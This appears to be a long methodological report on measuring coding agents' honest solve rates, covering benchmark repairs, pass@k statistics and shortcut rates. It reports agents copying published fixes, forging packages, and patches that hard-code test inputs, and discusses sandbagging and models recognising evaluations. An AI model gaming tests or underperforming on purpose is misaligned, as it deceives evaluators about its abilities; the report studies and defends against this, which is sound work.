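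Blind re-implementation is good evidence that an instruction contains enough information. It can't rule out that the instruction also gives away the answer, because a leak would make the second engineer's job easier, so the engineers had to look for leaks separately.

Dan and colleagues also let agents reach only the server that hosts their model. They added this restriction after one model copied published fixes on 351 tasks. They also remove the fix from the project's history and turn off web tools that a scaffold would run outside the agent's environment.

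V2 grades in a fresh container, a new copy of the task's software environment. The original system ran the tests in the environment the agent had just used, so a scripted agent could replace the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" and get full marks without touching the project's code. V2 saves the agent's changes as a patch and applies it to the new copy before running the tests, so a replaced program is not carried over.

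Some real agents exposed the same weakness by forging packages they couldn't download. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented package records or edited the shared package store on three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 forged a version of a module. These attempts passed in the agent's own environment but failed in the fresh container. A forgery inside the patch would carry over to the fresh container, so the team also searches patches for forged packages.

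In the finished set, every task's reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. The 11 systems in the main comparison solved between 87.2% and 99.4% of tasks, and each task was solved by at least one of the strongest systems. These results make it unlikely that the repairs made many tasks impossible. They are weaker evidence that the tests reject wrong solutions, because accepting a wrong solution also raises the score.

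### Wrong solutions that V2 accepts

Rajan tested for that error on 100 V2 tasks, sampled across the benchmark's software projects. Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task twice, once with the information an agent normally has and once with the tests added. A passing patch counted as an exploit only if it failed an extra test that the reference passed.

Rajan found an exploit on 23 of the 100 tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite any database-style query, but it was just a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments the tests tried. On another 35 tasks, a patch passed but Rajan's tests weren't enough to determine whether it was correct. This attacker therefore succeeded on between 23% and 58% of the tasks. Models judged which patches were wrong, with no human labels, although each of the 23 exploits failed a test that the reference passed.

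The fresh container and the closed network don't prevent these exploits, which rely on weak tests rather than on tampering or a leaked fix. V2's engineers discarded tasks when they found that the tests were too weak and, with one small exception, did not strengthen the tests. One of their main audits examined failed runs, so it couldn't reveal wrong solutions that passed. The other compared documents without running any code. Dan and colleagues mention an earlier automated audit for reward hacking, but they don't describe doing what Rajan did, which was to attack every task and check the resulting patches.

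Rajan's result doesn't show that V2 overstates honest solve rates by 23 points, because the attacker was trying to cheat and, in half of its attempts, could read tests that are hidden from an ordinary agent. Rajan also reports attacks and ordinary runs on DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written coding tasks. Attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks (8%). In ordinary runs, five leading models produced 1,344 passing patches, of which Rajan confirmed 12 (0.9%) as wrong.

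That 0.9% is a lower bound, because a patch counted only if it differed from the reference on a stated requirement and three model reviews called it wrong. Another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs, although Rajan notes that it used different models, runs and rules. The two figures are too far apart for either to be used to correct V2 scores.

An evaluator who has saved the patches from clean runs can check more directly by grading them again with the tests Rajan wrote to block the exploits on each of the 23 tasks. This requires no new model runs, and any patch that used to pass but now fails is worth reading.

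### Blocking exploits without rejecting honest work

Stronger tests bring back the risk of rejecting correct solutions. In an October 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues measured both this risk and the protection against shortcuts. They wanted to see whether today's models could prepare graders for more capable successors, so they had a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, harden the graders on two collections of command-line tasks. Three stronger models then attempted the tasks.

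The table gives the percentage of successful runs before and after hardening. The first three rows cover 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, and the others cover 155 tasks from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary runs | Attacks without hints | Attacks with the grader's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5 → 92.5 | 43.5 → 7.8 | 82.4 → 49.3 |
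| Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 → 91.2 | 69.9 → 12.1 | 99.3 → 63.1 |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.7 → 79.1 | 23.2 → 8.2 | 83.3 → 40.2 |
| SETA, GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2 → 90.3 | 69.0 → 20.2 | 80.6 → 66.2 |
| SETA, Claude Opus 5 | 95.3 → 90.3 | 90.1 → 35.1 | 98.9 → 74.2 |
| SETA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5 → 84.5 | 71.2 → 27.5 | 92.9 → 71.8 |

On Terminal Bench, ordinary solve rates moved by no more than two percentage points while attack success fell sharply. With three runs per task, two points is about six runs, which could easily be chance. The same was true of ordinary solve rates on 53 KernelBench tasks, where a different model did the hardening. On SETA the drop was larger, between 3.9 and 8.0 points, so an evaluator can't assume the Terminal Bench result will hold on another set of tasks.

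Zeng and colleagues' checks on each patch account for much of the good result. When they removed the review, the replay of known solutions and the fresh attempt together, Opus 5's ordinary solve rate on Terminal Bench ended at 71.2% instead of 91.2%. Removing only the replay brought it to 87.6%. Removing only the review or only the fresh attempt didn't lower it, so the checks seem to be partly redundant.

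The team counted every passing run toward the ordinary solve rates without checking how the agent had passed. If a few of the original passes were wrong solutions or unprompted shortcuts, a drop in the rate after hardening may correct that error. The rate could also stay steady because new wrong passes offset honest failures. For a clean baseline, the evaluator should read the runs on tasks where the result changed.

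Task selection also favours stability. Every task had to pass a preliminary check with Luna, and the Terminal Bench tasks needed known legitimate solutions for the replay. A grader that rejects an unusual method would do more damage on harder tasks, where a model might find no other method that works.

### Memory, suspicion and effort

A task can pass all five checks and still give a misleading solve rate because of problems in the model that changing the environment does not remove. The model may have memorized the solution, behave differently because the task looks like a test, or perform below its ability.

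Memorised solutions are a particular concern for benchmarks built from public code. Dan and colleagues tested models newer than the fixes in V2, and they list memorisation as a limitation. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. A remembered fix overstates a model's skill at repairing unfamiliar software. Memorisation matters less if the evaluator wants to know whether the model needed a shortcut, because a model that remembers the fix could have passed without one.

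One partial check is to compare passing patches with the reference. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports low similarity for its tasks, which counts against word-for-word copying from memory, but a model could still remember the idea and write it differently. When the fix is short, high similarity isn't clear evidence of copying either, since two programmers may independently write the same line.

Another check is to disguise the task. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, reworded the problem, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it does. A model that relies on remembered names should do worse on the disguised version. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.4-mini's solve rate fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Across four models the fall ranged from 6.0 to 14.4 points, and the largest was on a subset of 300 tasks that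 showed the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming lowered solve rates more than any other single change.

Disguising a task might make it harder, so Chen and colleagues also tested the disguise on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but the control is small. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks. A lower score on disguised tasks also doesn't show that the model memorized the fix itself. It may just be familiar with a well-known project.

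Newer or private tasks are safer, if there are enough of them. *DSEffi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science code, has 904 tasks from before June 2024 and only 96 from after. Pass rates were slightly lower on the newer tasks, but *DSEffi-Bench* treats the comparison as a sensitivity check because there are so few of them. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* uses original tasks and keeps 76 of its 100 private.

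A clean condition might also make a model suspect a test, since a project with no history and no network is unusual. *Truthgate* (2026) cites research that found models can recognise evaluations and can behave differently when they believe someone is watching. Evaluators can search the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion or ask it directly, as in *Training Natural Schemers* (2026). If suspicion is much more common in clean runs than in open ones, the difference between the two solve rates may not be due to the shortcut alone. If the model states little suspicion, that is only weak evidence that it has none, because it can suspect a test without writing that down.

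The honest solve rate will be too low if an agent gives up when it finds that the shortcut no longer works, or holds back on purpose. Run length is a partial check on giving up. In Dan and colleagues' tests of three open-weight models on V2, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as much text as the typical solved run with the same model and scaffold, so early quitting probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Longer failed runs don't rule out deliberate underperformance, since a model can write a lot without trying to succeed, and the failed tasks were probably harder to begin with.

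How the agent spends its time may be more informative. In the same tests, running the project's test suite after the final edit roughly doubled the odds of success, with scaffold, programming language and run length held constant. An agent that usually does this in open runs but skips it in clean ones may be making less effort.

The evaluator should also separate low effort from lack of time. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached V2's 50-minute limit in 78 runs, and 65 of those still passed on the work done by then. The other 13 make up about two fifths of its failures. Rerunning them with more time would show whether the time limit caused the failures. If they still failed, the model might lack the ability to solve those tasks or might be putting in too little effort, and the rerun wouldn't show which.

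## Estimating the honest solve rate with repeated attempts

One clean run per task is enough to estimate a model's average honest solve rate over a large set of tasks, but it gives little information about any particular task. Suppose a model has an honest solve rate of 20% on each of 100 tasks. If it attempts each task once under clean conditions, it will solve about 20. In a second round it will again solve about 20, but only about four of them will be tasks it solved the first time. An evaluator who called the first 20 solvable and the other 80 unsolvable would be sorting tasks by luck, since all 100 are equally hard for the model. To explain shortcuts, the evaluator needs information about the particular tasks where the model took them.

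Real agents' scores vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, using two scaffolds and two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or piece of a word). They ran each configuration of model, scaffold and temperature ten times. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points in overall score.

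Results on individual tasks were much less stable. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average round with the scaffold it was trained on. In five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. On 37.4% of tasks, some attempts would succeed and others fail, so a single run could produce either result.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation, because small numerical differences in the computation can still change a token. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. One run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Scores on tasks that award partial credit can vary just as much. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, describes an expense-claim task on which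 the same model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another.

### Estimating pass@k

The usual summary of repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds. On a task with honest solve rate *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate pass@k from *n* attempts, of which *c* succeeded. The standard estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's early coding model Codex:

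estimated pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent makes ten clean attempts at the duration task and two succeed. For *k* = 1, eight of the ten choices are failures, so the estimate is 1 − 8/10, or 20%. For *k* = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 56 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

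Putting the observed success rate straight into the first formula gives a biased estimate, as Chen and colleagues warn. Here it gives 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The bias appears when many evaluators each make ten attempts at a task whose true solve rate is 20%, and whose true pass@5 is therefore 67%. Some evaluators see no successes and others see four or five, and when each puts their own rate into the formula, their answers average only 59%. Unlucky evaluators underestimate pass@5 by more than lucky ones overestimate it, because pass@5 is already close to 100% when *p* is moderately high. With the estimator from Chen and colleagues, the answers average exactly 67%.

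So 78% is not necessarily closer to the truth than 67% for this one agent on this one task. The estimator is right on average, which is most useful when averaging over many tasks, but it is very noisy for a single task. With a true solve rate of 20% and ten attempts, its standard deviation for *k* = 5 is about 29 percentage points. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) points out that the noise is worst when *k* is close to *n*. At *k* = *n*, the estimate is 100% if any attempt succeeded and 0% otherwise.

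### Which k answers which question

Whether a model "could have solved" a task depends heavily on how many attempts count. Chen and colleagues show three Codex tasks, each with the probability that a single attempt passes. The other columns are calculated from those probabilities, assuming that attempts are independent.

| Codex task | One attempt | At least one of 10 | At least one of 100 | All 10 |
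|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 35% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |
| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | under 0.1% |

On the middle task, Codex would probably fail any given attempt, probably succeed at least once in ten attempts, and almost never succeed in all ten. Each of these probabilities is a different measure of what Codex can solve.

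To estimate what an open run would probably have done with the shortcut closed, the evaluator should use *k* = 1, which gives the honest solve rate *p* itself. The agent had one run when it took the shortcut, so the fair comparison is one clean run.

A larger *k* shows whether the model can find a solution at all. This is useful for judging capability, particularly if a user could run the model many times and recognise a good result, but it is a poor guide to what the agent faced in a single run. Codex would probably have needed more than 100 attempts at the string-decoding task, which gives little reason to say it could have done without a shortcut.

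*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as *k* grows, pass@k approaches the share of tasks on which the model has any chance of success, however small. When *k* is very large, almost any task therefore counts as solved. The paper proposes instead reporting the share of tasks whose success probability reaches a chosen threshold. Similarly, a task is solvable in this report if a particular model's honest solve rate on it reaches a stated threshold, at a stated budget and number of attempts.

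The relevant measure of reliability is the probability that all *k* attempts succeed, usually written pass^k. If *c* of *n* attempts succeeded, its estimator is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). An agent that solves a task in eight of ten attempts has an estimated pass@5 of 100% but an estimated pass^5 of only 22%. Someone who wants to give the agent this kind of work unsupervised would care more about pass^5.

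### Matching the budget

The evaluator should give clean runs the same limit as open runs, regardless of how much of it the agent used in the open runs. If an agent copies the list of answers two minutes into an open run with a 50-minute limit, it still has 48 minutes in which it could have written a parser, so the clean run should also have a 50-minute limit.

Late shortcuts are harder to interpret. Suppose the agent works on its parser for 45 minutes, keeps failing, and then copies the list. Fresh clean runs show how often it solves the task from the start, but not whether it could have solved it in the last five minutes of that attempt. To find out, the evaluator would have to restore the agent's state from just before it opened the list, remove the list, and rerun the last five minutes several times.

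Time limits are difficult to match because the same agent gets less done on a slower server. Limits on tokens or tool calls (the commands an agent issues) don't depend on the server's speed, but closing the shortcut can change how much useful work they allow. For example, an agent without network access may waste a dozen calls on failed downloads. Recording tokens, time and tool calls in both conditions and counting the clean runs that ended because they hit a limit both help reveal such problems.

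Some scaffolds let an agent submit its work, learn whether it passed, and try again within the same run. If open runs allow three submissions, clean runs should too, and all three count as one attempt. If each submission had an independent 20% chance of passing, the run would succeed 49% of the time. In practice, later submissions depend on what the agent learned from earlier ones. The estimator assumes that each of the *n* attempts is an independent draw from the model, so the three submissions should not be entered as separate attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises a related mistake, in which evaluators take *n* to be the number of test cases run on a single submission.

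For the same reason, pass@5 describes five separate attempts, each with a full budget and a fresh start. A single run with five times the budget might do better, because the agent can learn from its mistakes, or worse, because it can get stuck on a bad approach.

The temperature should also stay as it was in the open runs. Chen and colleagues found that a low temperature was best for pass@1 and a high one for pass@100 (0.2 and 0.8 for one small Codex model), since varied attempts are more likely to include a success. But an evaluator who raises the temperature to improve pass@100 is no longer measuring the agent that took the shortcuts. Temperature can have a large effect on the solve rate. On the simpler of their two scaffolds, Bjarnason and colleagues measured an average solve rate of 31.4% for DeepSWE-preview at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero.

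### When no attempt succeeds

If all *n* attempts fail, the estimator gives 0% for every *k*. That is a poor summary of the evidence, because a model can fail repeatedly on a task it sometimes solves. A better approach is to ask how high *p* could be without making such a run of failures very unlikely. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

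upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper limit on *p* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that fails a task ten times may still be able to solve it, because its honest solve rate could be as high as 26%. At that rate, pass@5 is 78%, so five more attempts would probably produce a solution.

The problem grows when an evaluator tests many tasks and picks out the ones with no successes. If a model has an honest solve rate of 10% on each of 100 tasks and attempts each task ten times, about 35 tasks will have no successes. The evaluator might conclude that the model took shortcuts on those 35 because it had no honest way to solve them, although they are no harder for it than the other 65.

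Combining tasks can give a tighter limit if the evaluator chose the group beforehand. Ten failures on each of 20 tasks make 200 failures, so the average honest solve rate across the group is at most about 1.5%, with the same confidence. This doesn't work for a group picked because its tasks had no successes, such as the 35 above.

Some evidence also suggests that ordinary repeated sampling misses solutions that a different procedure can find. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) gave four open-weight models 1,000 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, two sets of maths questions, and sampled six answers per problem. All six answers were wrong on 5.1% to 8.3% of the GSM8K problems and 28.7% to 43.5% of the MATH problems, depending on the model.

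The team then gave the same models six new attempts at each problem. In one, the model always chose the most likely next token. In the other five, it did the same, but the researchers replaced one of its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing the question) with an artificial value. These attempts used as many passes through the model as the six samples, which is what the team means by matched compute. Together, they solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the problems that the six samples had missed. The unedited attempt alone solved at most 5.9% of them.

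One of these problems is to count the ways to arrange ten coloured plates around a circular table without putting the two green ones next to each other. All six samples from one model were wrong. The unedited run and one of the edited runs reached the correct answer, 588.

These results show that a task can look harder under one way of generating answers than under another. They don't show that the ordinary model could have solved 10% to 23% of the unsolved problems, because five of the six new attempts came from a model whose internal state the researchers had edited. Six more ordinary samples would also have solved some of the problems, since six failures are compatible with a solve rate of up to 39%. In a more direct comparison, Zhou and colleagues replaced one ordinary sample with one edited run while keeping the total number of attempts fixed. On average, this solved only 1.66 more problems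 per 1,000. The models had only 3 to 12 billion parameters, and the team reports no confidence intervals.

### When wrong solutions pass

Zhou and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice set, where the second procedure solved 25.1% to 28.9% of the problems that sampling had missed. That share is higher than on the maths problems, but guessing may explain part of it. With ten options, six independent random guesses include the right answer 47% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026), a study of training methods for reasoning, excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparisons for this reason.

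The same thing happens whenever a grader accepts some wrong solutions. Let *f* be the probability that an incorrect attempt passes. If every correct solution passes, one attempt passes with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*. This is a simple case of the formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), which also allows for graders that reject correct solutions. The table shows the effect of *f* = 2%, assuming independent attempts. Each cell gives the true pass@k followed by the measured one.

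| Honest solve rate | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% → 2% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 87% |
| 1% | 1% → 3% | 10% → 26% | 63% → 95% |
| 20% | 20% → 22% | 89% → 91% | over 99.9% → over 99.9% |

A 2% chance of marking a failed attempt as solved hardly matters for a single attempt, but over 100 attempts it gives a task the model can never solve an 87% chance of appearing solved. An evaluator relying on pass@100 would wrongly conclude that the model could have solved most such tasks without the shortcuts it took.

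False passes distort the estimated solve rate most on hard tasks. About 7% of passes are false on a task with a 20% solve rate, compared with about two thirds on a task with a 1% solve rate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the general result that the false share of passes rises as the true solve rate falls.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) observed this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated at least 200 solutions from each model for each of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, and regraded the passing solutions with a much larger set of tests. In a hypothetical setup where someone resamples until a solution passes, the share of accepted solutions that were wrong rose with the number of attempts. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes came mainly from hard problems,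 where wrong solutions were more common. Weaker models had a larger share of false passes. Much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so the risk on some tasks can be much greater than the average value of *f*.

In maths, a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions step by step and found that such cases persisted across models, problem sets and sampling methods. They also found that pass@k (which they call pass@N) was more vulnerable to these false positives than other measures. These answers don't count as honest solutions when the task is meant to test reasoning, though they may for other tasks.

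A stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its written reasoning and its answer are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) defines it and uses a language model to judge the reasoning. But *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by inserting errors into solutions. The judges did not reliably detect errors in the steps, and they accepted most wrong answers when the reasoning led consistently to them. Such a judge therefore can't replace carefully reading the attempts that passed.

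Reading every pass takes a lot of work and isn't always necessary. One false pass changes little if a task has 18 passes in 20 attempts. But if a task has only one pass in 20, that pass is the only evidence that the model can solve it, and also the most likely to be false. Evaluators should read all the passes on tasks that have only a few. Keeping *k* moderate also helps. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32, because very large values reward repeated guessing.

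### Bayesian estimates from few attempts

Bayesian methods give a range of plausible solve rates instead of a single figure. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each solve rate seems before any runs, and updates it with the results. With a prior that treats all solve rates as equally likely, two successes in ten attempts give an average estimate of 25% for *p* and a 95% interval from 6% to 52%. The same calculation gives an average of 71% for pass@5, with an interval from 27% to 97%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this method for computing error bars on a single question. The pass@5 interval is so wide that the figure of 78% for one task is unreliable on its own.

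Hariri and colleagues propose replacing pass@k with such estimates. Under the even prior, their method ranks models in the same order as average success rate does, so its main addition is the interval. They suggest running more attempts until the interval reaches a width the evaluator chose in advance.

The even prior is questionable for hard tasks because it makes a solve rate of 90% as likely as one of 1%. After ten failures, the average estimate is still 8%. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, instead learn the prior from all the tasks together, by fitting a flexible distribution of solve rates to the success counts across a whole benchmark. They tested the method on recorded runs with 80 attempts per question, using only five to predict results for 60 attempts. On competition maths, the average error was 5 to 7 percentage points, compared with 13 to 15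 for putting observed success rates straight into the formulas. On a set of 3,600 science questions, it was 1.4 points, compared with 13.7.

Tironi and colleagues recommend the direct estimator when the number of attempts is at least *k*, and their statistical model only for larger values of *k* and for intervals. They tested only reasoning questions, not agents. With 30 maths problems and five attempts each, their 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The method estimates totals for a group of tasks, so it doesn't show whether a particular task is solvable. The choice of group matters for a clean baseline because tasks where the model took shortcuts may be harder than the rest. If so, fitting the distribution to every task in the benchmark could overstate the model's ability on those tasks.

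### Choosing n and k before the runs

An evaluator should choose *k*, *n* and the definition of a solvable task before seeing any clean results. Raising *k* can turn many unsolved tasks into solvable ones, which also raises the share of shortcuts that appear unnecessary. An evaluator who chose *k* after seeing the results could therefore adjust that share to fit a preferred conclusion.

A reasonable rule is to call a task solvable if the model has at least a 50% chance of solving it within *k* attempts. If the model fails all *n* attempts at a task, ruling out that it is solvable with 95% confidence requires *n* to be at least 4.33 times *k*, rounded up. A model exactly at the 50% threshold would then have less than a 5% chance of failing every attempt.

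| Question | *k* | Threshold for *p* | *n* | Not solvable | Solvable | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would this run probably have solved the task? | 1 | 50% | 5 | 0 successes | 5 | 1 to 4 |
| Is a solution within reach in a few attempts? | 5 | 12.9% | 22 | 0 successes | 7 or more | 1 to 6 |
| Is a solution within reach in ten attempts? | 10 | 6.7% | 44 | 0 successes | 7 or more | 1 to 6 |

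"Not solvable" here means only that *p* is below the threshold at this budget. The undecided range is wide because these are the smallest values of *n* that can rule a task out, and more attempts narrow it. For *k* = 1 with 20 attempts, a task is classified as below the threshold with up to 5 successes and above it with 15 or more. Evaluators should report the remaining tasks as undecided and publish *n* and *c* for every task, so that others can calculate results for a different *k*.

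The evaluator should also complete all *n* attempts, even if an early one succeeds. Stopping at the first success and dividing one by the number of attempts so far inflates the estimate, which averages 40% for a task with a true solve rate of 20%. Giving extra attempts only to tasks with no successes also biases the results upward, because some of those tasks will then be counted as solvable while the estimates for the other tasks are never rechecked. If the budget allows extra attempts, the evaluator can set a rule in advance based on the interval's width, as Hariri and colleagues suggest.

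Classifying 100 tasks individually, at 22 attempts each, takes 2,200 clean runs. Fewer runs per task may be enough if the evaluator only wants to compare average solve rates. On SWE-bench Verified, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about nine full rounds per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Their calculation assumes the typical variation they observed between rounds, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% significance level.

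## Matching difficulty and opportunity

An overall shortcut rate depends partly on how many tasks are too hard for the model. Suppose two models each take shortcuts on 5% of the tasks they can solve and 50% of the tasks they can't. If the first can solve 80 of 100 tasks and the second can solve 40, their overall shortcut rates are 14% and 32%.

| | Shortcuts on tasks it can solve | Shortcuts on tasks it can't solve | Overall shortcut rate |
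|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 4 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 14% |
| Second model | 2 of 40 | 30 of 60 | 32% |

The second model's overall shortcut rate is more than twice the first's, although the two models' rates match on tasks they can solve and also on tasks they can't. Equal overall rates can also mislead. A third model that can solve 90 tasks, and takes shortcuts on 27 of those and 5 of the other 10, has the same 32% overall rate as the second. But it takes shortcuts on 30% of the tasks it can solve, which is six times the second model's rate on such tasks.

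A fair comparison therefore has to match how difficult the tasks are for each model. It also has to match each model's opportunity to take shortcuts, because a model can't take a shortcut it never finds.

### Grouping tasks by the honest solve rate

To match difficulty, the evaluator runs each model on the same tasks in both conditions and groups the tasks by that model's own honest solve rate:

1. Run every task several times in the clean condition and split these runs at random into two halves.
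2. Use the first half to sort the tasks into groups, such as those the model solves in under 20% of runs, in 20% to 80%, and in over 80%.
3. Use the second half to measure the honest solve rate in each group.
4. Measure the shortcut rate in each group from the open runs, and compare the models group by group.

The clean runs are split because using the same runs to sort the tasks and to measure the clean pass rate would bias the comparison with the open runs. Suppose a model has an honest solve rate of 20% on every task, makes five clean and five open runs at each, and never takes the shortcut. By chance, it will fail all five clean runs on about a third of the tasks. On those tasks, its clean pass rate is 0% and its open pass rate is about 20%, so the shortcut seems to have raised the pass rate by 20 points. On tasks with at least two clean successes, the clean pass rate averages 45% and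 the open rate is still about 20%, so the shortcut seems to have lowered the pass rate by 25 points. A fresh set of clean runs would have a pass rate of about 20% in both groups.

Sorting on too few runs also understates real differences. Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 5% of runs on tasks with an honest solve rate of 80%, and in 50% of runs on tasks with an honest solve rate of 20%, with equal numbers of each. If one clean run sorts the tasks into solved and unsolved, some end up in the wrong group, and the measured shortcut rates are 14% and 41%. Sorting by the majority of five clean runs gives 8% and 47%, much closer to the true rates of 5% and 50%.

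An evaluator can get a single figure for each model by averaging its group rates, using the same weights for every model. With equal weights for solvable and unsolvable tasks, the average is 27.5% for each of the first two models and 40% for the third.

The two models' groups will contain different tasks. If the first model can solve everything the second can, there are 40 tasks that both can solve, 20 that neither can, and 40 that only the first can solve. The 20 tasks that are too hard for the first model might have unusually obvious shortcuts, which would raise its rate of shortcut use on unsolvable tasks. Comparing the models on the 60 tasks that fall in the same group for both removes this problem but leaves a smaller sample.

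### The weakness of human difficulty ratings

Some benchmarks come with human difficulty ratings, which take much less work to use than clean runs. But tasks with the same rating can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. Rajan's audit of SWE-bench Verified shows how this can lead to a wrong conclusion.

The first version of the audit used the results of 134 model submissions to the benchmark to compare 14 "hackable" tasks, whose tests had apparently accepted a wrong patch, with 35 "robust" ones. The pass rate was 25.64 percentage points higher on the hackable tasks. Software developers had rated the difficulty of every task, and when Rajan compared only tasks with the same rating, the gap fell to 14.14 points (95% confidence interval 11.80 to 16.48). It was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions. These results suggested that weak tests were inflating scores.

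A later version of the paper withdraws that interpretation. When Rajan labelled tasks as hackable at random within each difficulty rating, the gap was at least as large as the original 8% of the time. Three of the 14 tasks turned out not to be hackable, because the only patches that passed were equivalent to the correct fix. Removing those tasks reduced the gap to 7.6 points. The original confidence interval was narrow because it reflected only the variation between submissions. All 134 submissions had attempted the same 49 tasks, so adding more could not reduce the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be labelled hackable.

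A stronger attacking model found 28 hackable tasks, and this time the gap within ratings was 28.6 points, which random labels almost never matched. But all 28 were among the 32 tasks where the attacker passed the tests, with either a right or a wrong patch, and labelling those 32 tasks instead gave a gap of 27.1 points. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how easy the tasks are for models to pass, which the human ratings had not captured. Pooling three runs of the attacker left some evidence, which Rajan describes as real but modest, that weak tests raise the pass rate beyond this.

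The same mistake is possible with shortcut rates. If a model takes more shortcuts on one of two sets of tasks that people rated equally difficult, the tasks in that set may be harder for the model.

Rajan considered measuring difficulty by the average pass rate of many models, but rejected the idea because shortcuts raise the pass rate on hackable tasks and make them look easier than they are. Pass rates from clean runs don't have this distortion, as long as the shortcut is closed.

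### Matching opportunity

A model's shortcut rate is the share of runs in which it finds the shortcut, multiplied by the share of those runs in which it uses it. Suppose one model opens the folder containing the duration task's leaked answers in 80% of its runs and copies the answers in half of those. Another opens the folder in only 20% of its runs but copies the answers in all of those. The first model's shortcut rate is 40% and the second's is 20%, even though the second is more likely to use the shortcut once it finds it.

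Roth and colleagues gave models a shortcut in Wordle, a file containing the solution, and varied how hard the file was to find. They ran each model 30 times at each of six levels. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At the next, the agent had to list the contents of its home folder, and at the hardest, the file was encrypted and placed among decoys. Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 read the file in every run at the easiest level and in none at any other. The other three models read it less often as it became harder to find.

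Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5 would have had a shortcut rate of zero in an evaluation that left agents to discover the file themselves, which a reader might have mistaken for restraint. The rate of 100% doesn't reliably measure willingness either, because the prompt mentioned the file and a model could take that as permission to read it.

A benchmark can also record separately whether an agent found the shortcut and whether it used it. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with assignments in which the agent should do its own work, each containing a clue that leads to a shortcut. In one, a manager is assessing the agent's skill at protein design, and a leftover log names the file containing a colleague's designs. The agent has found the clue if it sees the log, but it has cheated only if it reads the colleague's designs.

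One comparison was between two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. To match the tasks, it included only the 69 examples with results for all eleven agents in a wider group. These examples covered locating photographs, creative writing, protein design and office work, with each kind of task weighted equally. The older models cheated less, partly because they found fewer of the clues. They also cheated less often after finding one, so the difference wasn't entirely due to opportunity.

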